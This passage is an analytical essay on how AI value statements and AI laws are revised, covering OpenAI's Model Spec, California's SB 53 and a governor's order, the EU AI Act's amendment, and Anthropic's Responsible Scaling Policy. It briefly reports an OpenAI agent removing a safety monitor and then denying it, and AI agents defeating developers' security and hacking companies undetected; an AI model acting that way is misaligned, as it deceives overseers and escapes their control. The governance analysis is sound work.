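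OpenAI revised its Model Spec in February 2025, adding an explicit commitment to intellectual freedom. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains this as the idea that AI should help people explore, debate and create without arbitrary restrictions. The company had asked around 1,000 people to review its models' behaviour and some proposed rules. These pilot studies led to some of the changes, though OpenAI acknowledged that they did not yet reflect a broad range of views.

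Later revisions, described in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, mostly followed changes in what the models could do and how people used them. In September 2025, as its models began to act on users' behalf, OpenAI added rules about keeping within an agreed scope and limiting irreversible side effects. It also made improvements based on another round of public input. In October it extended its guidance on self-harm to cover delusions and mania, and added a section on supporting users' ties with other people, even when someone sees the model as a companion. Much as with health and wind turbines, people had always valued friendship, but it became relevant to chatbot design only when some users grew attached to chatbots. OpenAI added principles for users under 18 in December and more guidance on teenagers in August 2026.

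OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains who makes these decisions. Anyone at the company can propose a change, dozens of employees have written parts of the text, and a group from several departments approves the final version. Public feedback, problems found internally, changes in policy and new capabilities usually prompt updates. The company argues that more intelligent models will not make the document unnecessary, because intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs a model should make between values.

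The revision of 29 October 2026 reorganised the text more than earlier revisions did. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* arranges the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains that its models now take more consequential actions and meet situations their instructions do not cover, so they need to understand what people intend and value. This resembles the start of an inquiry in van de Poel and Kudina's account, except that OpenAI wants the model to do some of the interpreting.

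OpenAI also limits how far the model should take this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about a user who wants to send an angry email. The model may point out that the user could regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists new guidance on using context, supporting human agency and following social norms. OpenAI dropped most of its detailed style rules so that the model can adapt to people's preferences. It kept a stronger default of approaching questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks for a particular point of view.

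Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy, with the "red line" principles unchanged. But he objects to some of the cuts. "Love humanity" and "be curious" each had its own section, which OpenAI removed or reduced as part of the style guidance. He also regrets that OpenAI moved the rule on controlling side effects from "root" level, where no user or developer can override it, to "user" level, where an explicit user instruction can. An AI model he consulted predicted that this move would make no practical difference, and OpenAI expanded its guidance on side effects in the same revision.

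OpenAI asked the public to say where they disagree with the new balance, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). It asked for these comments when it released the finished text, whereas participants in the earlier pilot studies had seen proposed rules. OpenAI also admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. A week before the revision, it had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. A review of written values therefore has to compare them with what the system does, and OpenAI has published a set of tests for doing this.

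### What a scheduled re-examination would involve

Neither company has committed itself to re-examining its values on a fixed date. A public authority could do so, and it would need to prepare for the review when it first makes the decision. Suppose a welfare ministry is choosing a system to decide benefit claims and cares about two objectives, accuracy and explainability. It scores each option from 0 to 100 on both. If *w* is the weight on accuracy, the total is

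total = w × accuracy + (1 − w) × explainability

The scores below are invented.

| Option | Accuracy | Explainability | Total at w = 0.8 | Total at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque system | 90 | 30 | 78 | 66 |
| Simple system with clear rules | 75 | 70 | 74 | 73 |
| Opaque system, with an official writing reasons for each refusal | 82 | 55 | 76.6 | 71.2 |

The opaque system has the highest total when accuracy has a weight of 0.8, and the simple system has the highest total when that weight falls to 0.6. The opaque system scores 15 points higher than the simple one on accuracy and 40 points lower on explainability. It is therefore better than the simple one only if a point of accuracy is worth more than about 2.7 points of explainability, which means an accuracy weight above about 0.73.

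If the ministry had published only the totals of 78 and 74, later reviewers would have to repeat the whole assessment to find out how sensitive the choice was to the scores and weights. With each score and weight listed separately, they can change the weights in a few minutes, correct a score if the meaning of explainability has changed, or add a column for a new value.

The third option illustrates what Van Der Weij and colleagues call value robustness, meaning that a design remains good enough when people rank, interpret or specify the relevant values differently. They suggest looking for the option with the best average across several sets of values. The third option is not the best at either weight, but it has the highest average, at 73.9 against 73.5 for the simple system and 72 for the opaque one. Its lead is small and depends on which sets of weights the analyst includes, just as an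 average over simulated futures depends on which futures are included.

The ministry would also set a date for the review, say two years after the system starts, and name the people who will conduct it. Before then, it could collect evidence of changing values from large surveys such as the World Values Survey, or from ValueMonitor, a tool that Van Der Weij and colleagues recommend for tracing values in written texts. ValueMonitor might show sooner a change in how newspapers, complaints or court rulings discuss automated decisions. A citizens' panel could then propose new weights.

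Reviewers should ask some questions in private. Van de Poel describes research by Cristina Bicchieri on "pluralistic ignorance", in which people follow a norm that most of them reject, because each believes the others support it. For example, surveys in several countries where female genital cutting is widespread find low support for it. Officials in the welfare ministry might all defend the opaque system in a meeting for a similar reason. Reviewers could ask them anonymously for their own view, and then for what they think their colleagues believe, to show any difference between the two.

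Finally, the ministry would keep a record of dissent. A minority might have wanted a weight of 0.6 because they expected claimants to have trouble challenging mistakes. If the ministry records that reason with the vote, reviewers can check two years of appeals to see whether the minority was right. A method that keeps only the points of consensus, as the 2023 vote did, would lose this information.

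### Revision as an excuse

An organisation can use a review as a respectable way to drop an inconvenient promise. The welfare ministry might find that writing reasons for its decisions takes more staff than it expected, and then announce that the public now cares less about explanations. AI companies have faced similar suspicions when they changed their safety commitments.

Van de Poel distinguishes between describing a value change and judging it. A survey can show that people care less about explanations than they did, but the change might be progress, regress, neutral or too uncertain to judge. He suggests that a change in values may be justified when people have new information or experience. Reviewers could therefore require anyone who proposes to weaken a commitment to name what people have learned since it was adopted. The cost of writing reasons is new information, and it may justify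 a cheaper way of giving them. It does not show that claimants need them less, and the ministry should not describe a budget problem as a change in values.

Some of OpenAI's changes pass this test easily. The company used to advise models to show their work before answering hard calculations, and it explains that newer models learn to do this in training. Its treatment of "love humanity" is harder to defend this way. OpenAI justifies it by saying that style should adapt to people's preferences, and Mowshowitz replies that loving humanity is not a matter of style. The changelog line he quotes about side effects records the move to user level without explaining it.

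OpenAI also has its own interests. One of the company's three goals in the October 2025 version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) is to protect its licence to operate from legal and reputational harm. OpenAI's defence is that published rules make every change explicit. There is some truth in this, since Mowshowitz published his comparison within five days of the revision. But publication lets critics see a change without letting them stop it, because OpenAI has given them neither a vote nor a legal right to block it.

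### Value drift

Even honest revisions can add up to a large change that nobody chose. Suppose the ministry starts with a weight of 0.4 on explainability and each review lowers it by 10% of its current value. No single cut looks important, but after the fourth review the opaque system scores higher than the simple one, and after the tenth the weight is only 0.14.

A good safeguard is to compare every proposed revision with the original version as well as the latest one, so that reviewers have to justify the total change. A large difference may reflect how much society has learned since the original, so it would not prove that something had gone wrong. But if the recorded reasons support only small adjustments, they do not together justify abandoning the original value. OpenAI's dated public versions of the Model Spec make this comparison possible, although Mowshowitz's comparison covers only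 the most recent revision.

### AI's influence on the people who judge it

Using AI systems every day may also lead people to value what those systems are good at. Someone who gets quick, confident answers from an AI might gradually stop expecting reasons. Reviewers would then find that people valued explainability less and recommend more opaque systems, which would strengthen the habit. Van Der Weij and colleagues describe a similar effect in social media, which may create a negative emotional climate and so lead people to value security more.

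Technology has always influenced values, and the influence can be legitimate. Van de Poel discusses the view that the birth control pill changed sexual morality. Many people would attribute that change to new freedom and experience rather than manipulation. Patients who stop asking for explanations because years of records show that a diagnostic system is reliable have also learned from experience. It would be different if they stopped because the system flattered them or made asking questions tiresome.

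To gather evidence on which of these has happened, reviewers could survey people's values before a system is introduced, then compare how those values change among heavy users and among people who rarely use it. Heavy users may have held different values to begin with, so a trial that introduces the system in randomly chosen offices would be more convincing. The developer should not run the survey, and panel members could deliberate without help from the system they are judging. These precautions become less effective once nearly everyone uses AI, so the ministry should record people's values early.

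OpenAI's rule that a model should not assume which opinions a user wants to hear may reduce the problem. But the company also chooses the defaults that a great many people encounter, and even a model that is fully objective by OpenAI's standards could lead users to adopt those standards.

### Values that should be hard to revise

Some values should not depend on a review every two years. If a majority became willing to let an AI system refuse benefits to an unpopular minority without a hearing, changing the weights to match would be wrong. The weighted total is also unsuitable for basic rights because a high enough accuracy score can offset any loss elsewhere.

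A government can protect such values by setting minimum standards before it applies any weights. If every option must score at least 50 for explainability, the opaque system is excluded even when accuracy has a weight of 0.99. Changing the minimum could require a larger majority, two successive votes or the approval of a court. The regular review would then cover only the options that meet the minimum.

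The Model Spec has a similar structure, with root-level rules that users and developers cannot override within a conversation. But OpenAI can rewrite these rules through its ordinary process, as it did with the one on side effects, so they may still be easy to revise. A constitution that a parliament could amend by simple majority would have the same weakness.

Even basic rights need some reinterpretation. In the early years of the internet, people valued storing information permanently. Then people began to lose their jobs over old posts, including a teacher who was dismissed over a photograph that showed her with alcohol. Van de Poel notes that court cases against Google around 2014 gave the idea of a right to be forgotten a more lasting form. If existing rights could not have been reinterpreted, people harmed in this way would have had less protection.

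One possible rule is to make rights easy to extend and hard to reduce. This works well when an extension takes nothing from anyone else, but many extensions take something away from other people. A right to have information removed limits what others can find out, and a right to a full explanation of a decision might expose another person's data. Reviewers should therefore apply the stricter procedure for reducing rights whenever a proposal would weaken somebody's existing protection, even if its supporters describe it as an extension.

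## Scheduled review in law: California and the European Union

OpenAI and Anthropic can choose whether and when to re-examine their values, but a legislature can set a review date in law, as California and the European Union have done for AI. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires developers of frontier models to publish safety information and report serious incidents. It took effect in 2026, and its first review is due by 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, covers many more uses of AI and contains seven review duties. Both governments have begun large revisions without waiting for their main scheduled reviews, the EU in November 2025 and California in September 2026.

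### Ways to write change into a law

A review clause requires someone to examine a law by a set date and report on it. The law stays as it is until someone with the power to amend it acts. Under an expiry date, or sunset clause, the law lapses unless the legislature renews it. The American terrorism insurance act of 2002 had one, so Congress was debating the act again in 2007, when RAND's analysts offered their simulations. An updating power lets a minister, regulator or commission change a specified part of a law, such as a number or a list in an annex, without passing a new one. A conditional deadline starts a duty when some event occurs, for instance when technical standards are ready.

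The tools differ most in what happens when politicians do nothing.

| Tool | Result if nobody acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Review clause | The rule stays | SB 53's yearly report |
| Expiry date | The rule ends | Terrorism insurance act of 2002 |
| Expiry date with automatic renewal | The power continues | The European Commission's five-year powers under the AI Act |
| Updating power | The rule stays | The Commission's power over the AI Act's computing threshold |
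| Conditional deadline | The duty does not start | The Commission's 2025 proposal for high-risk AI, without its latest dates |

A law with an expiry date is easier to end than one with a review clause, because its opponents only have to block renewal rather than win a vote to repeal it. Legislatures will often be deadlocked over AI, so what happens to a law by default may matter more than the quality of the review. An expiry date suits a drastic emergency power, such as one to shut down data centres, which should end unless somebody can justify keeping it. It is a poor fit for a reporting duty, because a deadlock would cut off information lawmakers need to decide whether to renew it.

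### SB 53's yearly report

Each year the California Department of Technology must assess recent evidence and recommend whether to update three definitions. A "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning or other substantial modification. A "frontier developer" has trained such a model or started to. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

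Fixed numbers like these go out of date. The law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that more developers could cross the computing threshold as chips improve and investment continues, so a law meant for a few companies at the frontier could eventually cover many others. The computing power used to train AI models grew four- to fivefold a year on average between 2010 and 2024. A developer that trains with 10^25 operations today and keeps that pace would cross California's threshold in 17 to 20 months.

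The threshold can also become too high. Suppose better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year. A model trained in 2027 with 5 × 10^25 operations could then match one that took 2 × 10^26 in 2025, but SB 53 would not cover the newer model. The department may therefore have good reasons both to raise and to lower the threshold in the same year, and its choice would depend on whether it worries more about burdening companies behind the frontier or about missing dangerous models.

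The law requires the department to consider five factors. Two are similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules, and input from academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies. Two more are how well a developer can tell, before training or releasing a model, whether the law will apply, and how complicated that judgement is. The fifth is whether anyone other than the developer can verify the answer.

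The last three factors favour some kinds of definition over others, as a rough comparison shows.

| Possible test | Known before training? | Simple to apply? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | Yes, if the developer keeps to its plan | Fairly | Only with access to company records |
| Last year's revenue | Yes | Yes | Often, from published accounts |
| Results on tests of dangerous abilities | No | No | Yes, if they can test the model |

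Test results come closest to what the law is about, but they do worst on two of the three factors. Revenue does best but is a poor guide to danger, since a small company could train a harmful model. The department is likely to keep using indirect measures unless it gives more weight to the law's general aim that the definitions identify models and developers at the frontier.

If a federal law or regulation defines the same terms, the department must align with it as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow. Congress had passed no such law by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article on the news site Transformer, describes three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, all of which would let a federal regulator block dangerous models. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, contains something like an updating power, because the government could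 later require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The department invited the public to comment on the three definitions through an online form and promised to publish the answers under the senders' names. It would consider only comments that arrived before 1 June 2026, seven months before the report is due. The department needs time to read the comments, but the early deadline meant they could not address later events, including the incidents that led the governor to order a separate review in September.

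The department can only recommend changes to the legislature, which decides whether to make them. An earlier version of the bill would have let the state's attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. According to a California Assembly analysis, lawmakers replaced that power with the yearly report. This keeps an important choice with elected representatives and prevents one official from suddenly bringing a developer under the law, but it delays corrections. The governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. If a recommendation made on 1 January 2027 followed the same calendar, it would change the law a year later. At METR's latest rate, the length of the tasks AI can complete would grow tenfold in that time.

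The department does not appear to have published its first recommendations by early December 2026. California's official list of agency reports, *Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives a due date every January and no final year. If the legislature ignores one report, it will therefore receive another, which puts some pressure on it, although it never has to vote.

### The review that California had not scheduled

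On 18 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a different review. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products. It also cites AI agents that had defeated their developers' security measures and hacked other companies, in some cases for months before anyone noticed. Newsom gave the state's Government Operations Agency 59 days, until 16 November, to recommend changes to the law.

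He asked about four possible changes. Large frontier developers might have to let independent organisations work inside their laboratories and audit them. Such organisations might also have to verify the safety documents that companies file. Every frontier model might need a "kill switch", with regular checks that it works. And the state might widen its definition of a reportable incident to include more cases in which a developer loses control of a model.

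The agency consulted four outside experts and the state's emergency services, and went beyond the questions it was asked. According to the Governor of California's 18 November announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the agency recommends that the state itself set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and use. Under its proposals, the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input, a subject the order had not mentioned.

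The scheduled review could not have produced these proposals, because the Department of Technology's report covers only who falls under the law, not what they must do. If lawmakers adopt standards for every AI company, the three definitions will matter less than they do now. The order was also faster. The agency finished in two months, while the Department of Technology still had seven months until its deadline when it closed its call for comments.

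But an unscheduled review depends on a governor who wants one. Nothing in SB 53 required Newsom to respond to the incidents, and his term ends in January 2027. The order also requires the agency to finish preparing for two other new laws, on independent verification and on AI auditors, by May and December 2027, after he leaves office. A successor with different views could drop the recommendations, but the yearly report would still be due.

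*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats SB 53 mainly as a way to collect evidence for later laws. Companies decide how to manage their risks and disclose what they do, and public bodies check their claims. On this view, the fact that California is already considering stronger rules does not mean SB 53 has failed. But the report also warns that early choices, such as which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports, will shape the state's approach for years. If the first definition of a covered company were too narrow, later reviewers would have no incident reports from the companies it missed, and they might take the lack of reports as a sign that those companies are safe.

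### The AI Act's timetable

The AI Act bans some practices outright and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include stand-alone systems for purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and safety components in products such as toys and medical devices. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties. *Article 112* requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to review different parts of the Act at different intervals.

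| When | What the Commission reviews |
|---|---|
| Every year | The uses listed in Annex III and the banned practices |
| By August 2028, then every three years | Voluntary codes of conduct |
| By August 2028, then every four years | New areas for Annex III, transparency duties and supervision |
| By August 2028, then every four years | Standards for energy-efficient general-purpose models |
| By August 2028, once | Whether its own AI Office has enough powers and resources |
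| By August 2029, then every four years | The whole Act, including whether the EU needs a new agency |
| By August 2031, once | Enforcement |

The Act requires a yearly review of the lists that new products are most likely to make obsolete and a less frequent review of its own structure. This is sensible, since nobody can judge an enforcement system before it has handled some cases. But four years is a long time between reviews of the areas in Annex III. If AI companions turned out to do serious harm in 2029, the next scheduled review of whether to add them as an area would not come until 2032.

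The Commission can also change parts of the Act itself through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers granted by the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* sets out the conditions for changing Annex III through these acts. The Commission may add a use only if it falls within an area already on the list and the systems threaten health, safety or fundamental rights. It could add a new kind of hiring software, because employment is on the list. Adding AI companions as a new area would require a full law, and a new ban would too, because the Commission's delegated powers do not cover the banned practices.

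Another of these powers covers the computing threshold for general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure, is among those with the most advanced capabilities, and its developer therefore has extra duties. The European Commission says it may change this number or add others as the technology develops. It can also designate individual models on other grounds, including test results and the number of users. A dangerous model below the threshold could therefore come under the EU's stricter rules, whereas Californian lawmakers would have to rewrite a definition to cover it.

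Parliament and the Council keep some control over the Commission. A delegated act takes effect only if neither objects within three months, a period either can extend by another three. The Commission holds most of these powers for five years from August 2024, and they renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the end. The deadline gives both institutions a set time to reconsider in 2029, while automatic renewal prevents the powers from lapsing through inaction. Either institution can also revoke the powers at any time. The yearly review lasts only as long as these powers do, so ending them would also end the review.

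### The amendment of 2026

The EU banned certain AI practices from February 2025 and applied the duties on general-purpose models from August 2025. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for high-risk systems in products a year later. Companies were supposed to have technical standards before the duties started, showing them how to meet requirements such as accuracy and human oversight, but the standards were late. Several member states had also been slow to set up the authorities that would supervise the rules.

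On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed to make the start of the high-risk duties depend on the availability of standards and other support. The duties would begin six months after the Commission confirmed that enough support was in place for stand-alone systems, and twelve months after for products. They would begin no later than 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for products, even if the standards were not ready.

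The European Parliament and the Council dropped the condition but kept the dates. Their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) starts the high-risk duties on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for products. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied.

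The amendment also made the Act stricter in places. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A developer breaks the ban by selling a system for this purpose, or one that foreseeably produces such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. Parliament and the Council refer to the yearly review of banned practices and to the spread of "nudification" apps since they adopted the Act. This is the best evidence so far that a review clause helped change an AI law, though the harm was so visible that lawmakers might have acted without one.

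The delay had no such connection to the timetable. The first of the broader reviews is not due until August 2028, and the European Commission says the proposal grew out of consultations during 2025 that revealed problems in carrying out the Act. The proposal then took just over eight months to become law, even though its supporters were working against a deadline.

The article that lets the Commission add uses to Annex III is in the part of the Act that Parliament and the Council delayed, and artificialintelligenceact.eu shows it applying only from December 2027. Until then, if the Commission finds a gap in the list during its yearly review, it apparently cannot fill the gap by delegated act and would have to propose a law.

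### A condition or a date

A conditional deadline resembles a trigger in an adaptive plan, except that the signpost is the government's readiness rather than the danger from AI. The table applies three designs to stand-alone high-risk systems, using invented completion dates for standards.

| Commission confirms that standards are ready | Condition only | Condition with a latest date (proposed) | Fixed date (adopted) |
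|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | 1 July 2027 | 1 July 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| 1 October 2027 | 1 April 2028 | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| Never | Never | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |

A condition with no latest date adapts best to the progress of the standards, and it never forces a company to comply without them. But it lets whoever controls the standards decide when the duties begin. Companies help write technical standards, and some would benefit from delay. The Commission's proposal removed most of this danger by setting a latest date, so the condition could bring the duties forward but could not delay them past that date.

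By choosing a fixed date, Parliament and the Council ruled out an earlier start, which would have added five months of protection in the first row of the table. But a hospital buying software in early 2027 knows which rules will apply, without having to guess when the Commission will be satisfied, and supervisors can plan their recruitment. If the standards are late again, companies will face the problem that led to the amendment. Parliament and the Council ask the Commission to have the necessary support in place in good time, but the duties will start even if it does not.

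A fixed date also creates certainty only if people believe it. The old date was fixed as well, and companies deciding in the spring of 2026 whether to pay for compliance could not be sure that it would hold. Suppose that preparing on time costs a company 10. Waiting costs 6 if lawmakers postpone the duties again, because clear standards make the work cheaper, and 16 if they do not, because the company has to rush. With *q* as the probability of another postponement, the expected cost of waiting is

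6q + 16(1 − q) = 16 − 10q

Waiting is cheaper when *q* is above 0.6. A company that put the probability at 20% before 2026 may well put it higher now. If enough companies wait, few will be ready in December 2027, and lawmakers will hear the same argument for another delay. Cooley advises readers to keep preparing, partly because several other duties already apply.

Lawmakers could make a date more believable by saying in advance what would justify moving it. For example, the law might allow a duty to be postponed once, only if standards are missing and only for the requirements that need them. This would combine some of the certainty of a fixed date with the flexibility of a condition, though a later parliament could always repeal these limits.

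### Two readings of the delay

Supporters see the postponement as a government learning from experience. Industry and member states had warned that companies could not show they complied with the Act while the standards did not exist. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also names technical standards as a major difficulty that helped drive the change. Parliament and the Council add that experience with the parts of the Act already in force can inform the rest, and that keeping the old date would have raised costs unnecessarily. Small companies would probably have suffered most, since they can least afford lawyers to interpret unclear requirements.

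Critics argue that the EU backed down before its rules had been tested. European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, was among the organisations that attacked the Commission's wider package of changes to digital law as a rollback of people's protections. In the critics' view, the experience that lawmakers cited came from preparing for the high-risk duties. Because those duties had never applied, no one could yet know whether they would prevent unfair hiring decisions or dangerous medical software. The EU institutions had also set the original deadline themselves, and people who need protection from faulty systems must now wait because officials and standards bodies missed it.

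The delay will also have effects after it ends, because high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly. Under the original date, a company that first sells a recruitment tool in March 2027 would have had to comply from the first sale. Now it can keep selling the same design after December 2027 without complying, even to new customers. Developers update AI software often, so many of these exemptions may be short, but that depends on which updates count as significant. The exemption also gives developers a reason to release products before the duties start and then avoid significant design changes. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

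The evidence supports the claim that the EU was not ready. That does not mean every high-risk duty had to wait, because some depend less on technical standards. For example, a company can keep records of how its system behaves before experts agree on how to measure accuracy. Lawmakers could have started such duties on time and postponed the rest, which would have given the Commission some experience of the high-risk rules before the reviews due in August 2028. Instead, the duties for stand-alone systems will have applied for only eight months by then, and those for products will start on the day the reviews are due.

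### What information should change a law

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) examines how four prominent AI frameworks allow for change: a voluntary American standard for managing risk, China's interim rules on generative AI, President Biden's 2023 executive order and the AI Act. All four could change in some way, but none specified what information should prompt a change. Biden's order is an extreme case, since his successor could revoke it without any finding about AI, and did so in January 2025.

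SB 53 was not among the four, but it fits the pattern. It gives the Department of Technology five factors for judging a definition, most of which concern whether the definition is workable. The law names no test result, number of incidents or change in training cost that would require a new threshold. The department could defend recommending either 10^25 or 10^27 operations under the same factors.

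Kolt and colleagues thought it unclear what the EU would need to learn before adding a system to the AI Act's high-risk list. That finding now needs some qualification. The Act requires the European Commission to show that the system falls in a listed area and threatens health, safety or rights. The AI Office must also develop a method for evaluating risk levels, and in a 2026 report on the high-risk and banned lists, the Commission set out the legal criteria and described how it had gathered outside evidence. The EU therefore has criteria and a procedure, but it still has no trigger that would oblige the Commission to act, and two commissioners could reach opposite conclusions from the same complaints about a hiring tool.

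Kolt and colleagues do not think this is necessarily a defect. Rules that try to foresee every contingency will miss some, and open-ended standards let a regulator respond to events that nobody imagined. California's experience supports this view. Legislators writing SB 53 in 2025 might have listed a large cyberattack as a trigger for review without thinking of AI agents quietly hacking other companies for months. Newsom could respond to the actual events because he was not limited to a list of triggers.

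They also warn against waiting for complete evidence. When a harm can spread from one system to others, the damage from delay may compound while the burden of early safeguards only adds up, so regulators may have to act on interim results. An open-ended review clause permits this but does not require it. Officials who want to avoid a quarrel with industry can always say that the evidence is not yet good enough, and no one can show that they have broken a rule.

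Lawmakers could specify only what starts a review and leave the response open. California might require a report within 60 days if independent testers found that a model trained below the threshold matched the dangerous abilities of one above it, or if the state received more than a set number of serious incident reports in a quarter. The governor's order suggests that 60 days is enough. The department could still recommend no change, but it would have to explain why while the evidence was fresh, and the legislature could commit to a vote. The yearly report would remain as a safeguard against gradual changes that trigger no earlier report, such as a slow fall in the cost of training. The EU could add a similar duty to its yearly review, so that a cluster of serious incidents involving one kind of system would require the Commission to decide by a deadline whether that kind belongs on the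 high-risk list.

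## AI companies' safety plans with capability thresholds

California and the EU have mostly not specified which findings should change their AI laws. The largest AI companies have been more specific in their safety plans, which use if-then commitments. If a model reaches a stated capability threshold, the company commits to having stated safeguards in place before it trains the model further or releases it. But the companies adopted these plans voluntarily, and each judges for itself whether a model has reached a threshold.

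### How an if-then commitment works

A typical threshold is a model's ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use biological or chemical weapons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one test in which evaluators ask novices to simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and compare the two groups' success rates. If 5 of 50 novices succeed alone and 20 of 50 succeed with the model, the model has quadrupled the success rate, but someone still has to decide whether that is enough to trigger the safeguards.

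Anthropic published the first such plan, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) explains that the policy was meant for risks that did not exist when the company wrote it but could emerge quickly. The company grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail, and left the higher levels mostly blank until it knew more. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

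OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted broadly similar plans. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has two levels. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. An internal safety group makes recommendations, and the company's leaders decide whether to accept them. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the first version of its plan, from May 2024, the company aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and after every three months of further fine-tuning.

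### Anthropic's thresholds and who applies them

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds. For each one, Anthropic gives its own plan and a more demanding recommendation for the whole industry.

| If AI systems can... | Anthropic plans to... |
|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections, such as filters on dangerous content and access controls |
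| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend protections of at least that strength to more uses, and share likely threats with policymakers |
| Carry out serious sabotage in settings where people rely on them heavily | Publish what it knows about their abilities, their behaviour and its monitoring |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Log all critical development work, research stronger security and test its models' behaviour systematically |

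The company's own plan can fall well short of what it recommends for the industry. At the second threshold, it promises protections similar to those of ASL-3, but it thinks the industry would probably need security near level 4 on RAND's five-level scale.

For now, Anthropic applies the fourth threshold only to AI research. Models would meet it if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It would also be met if AI progress ran at double its earlier pace, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seemed likely to lead to further acceleration. In Anthropic's example of doubling, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, so effective scale grows ninefold. At double the pace, one year would bring two years' growth, or 81-fold (9 × 9). Doubling the researchers' productivity would not necessarily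 double the pace of progress.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a new internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier ones. The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and what the company does next. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company's public mission, normally see the report after they approve it. The board and the Trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models create much of the risk anyway. An outside expert must review any heavily redacted report that covers a model past the fourth threshold.

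### Nine versions

Anthropic has issued nine versions of the policy since 2023, and several changes reduced the warning time. In October 2024 it replaced a required safety margin of six times the computing power with informal estimates, and it lengthened one interval between full assessments from three months to six. It said that nobody could yet say how large a margin should be, and that the shorter interval had left its staff too little time to improve their tests. At METR's latest doubling time, the length of the tasks AI can complete grows to about 1.8 times its starting value in three months and 3.2 times in six.

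Other changes corrected thresholds that Anthropic had come to think were wrong. The first version treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for stricter safeguards. By late 2024 the company believed that this ability, at the level it had specified, did not require stricter safeguards, so it made the trigger a "checkpoint" for further testing. It also added a threshold for AI research, which it has since revised repeatedly. In April 2026 it made the plan stricter by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews.

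The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic revised its policy. In the 2023 version, quoted by PC Gamer, the ASL system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outpaced the company's ability to follow its safety procedures. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks everyone should do. Anthropic says of the second list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

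Anthropic gave three reasons. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave unclear results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Second, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND describes its highest security standard as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

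Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on competitors and apply once it has, or is about to have, a model past the fourth threshold.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Its commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence that all those with such models have contained the risk | Delay until its own protections are as good |
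| A rival is close behind and has weak safeguards | None, though it would "strongly consider pausing" |

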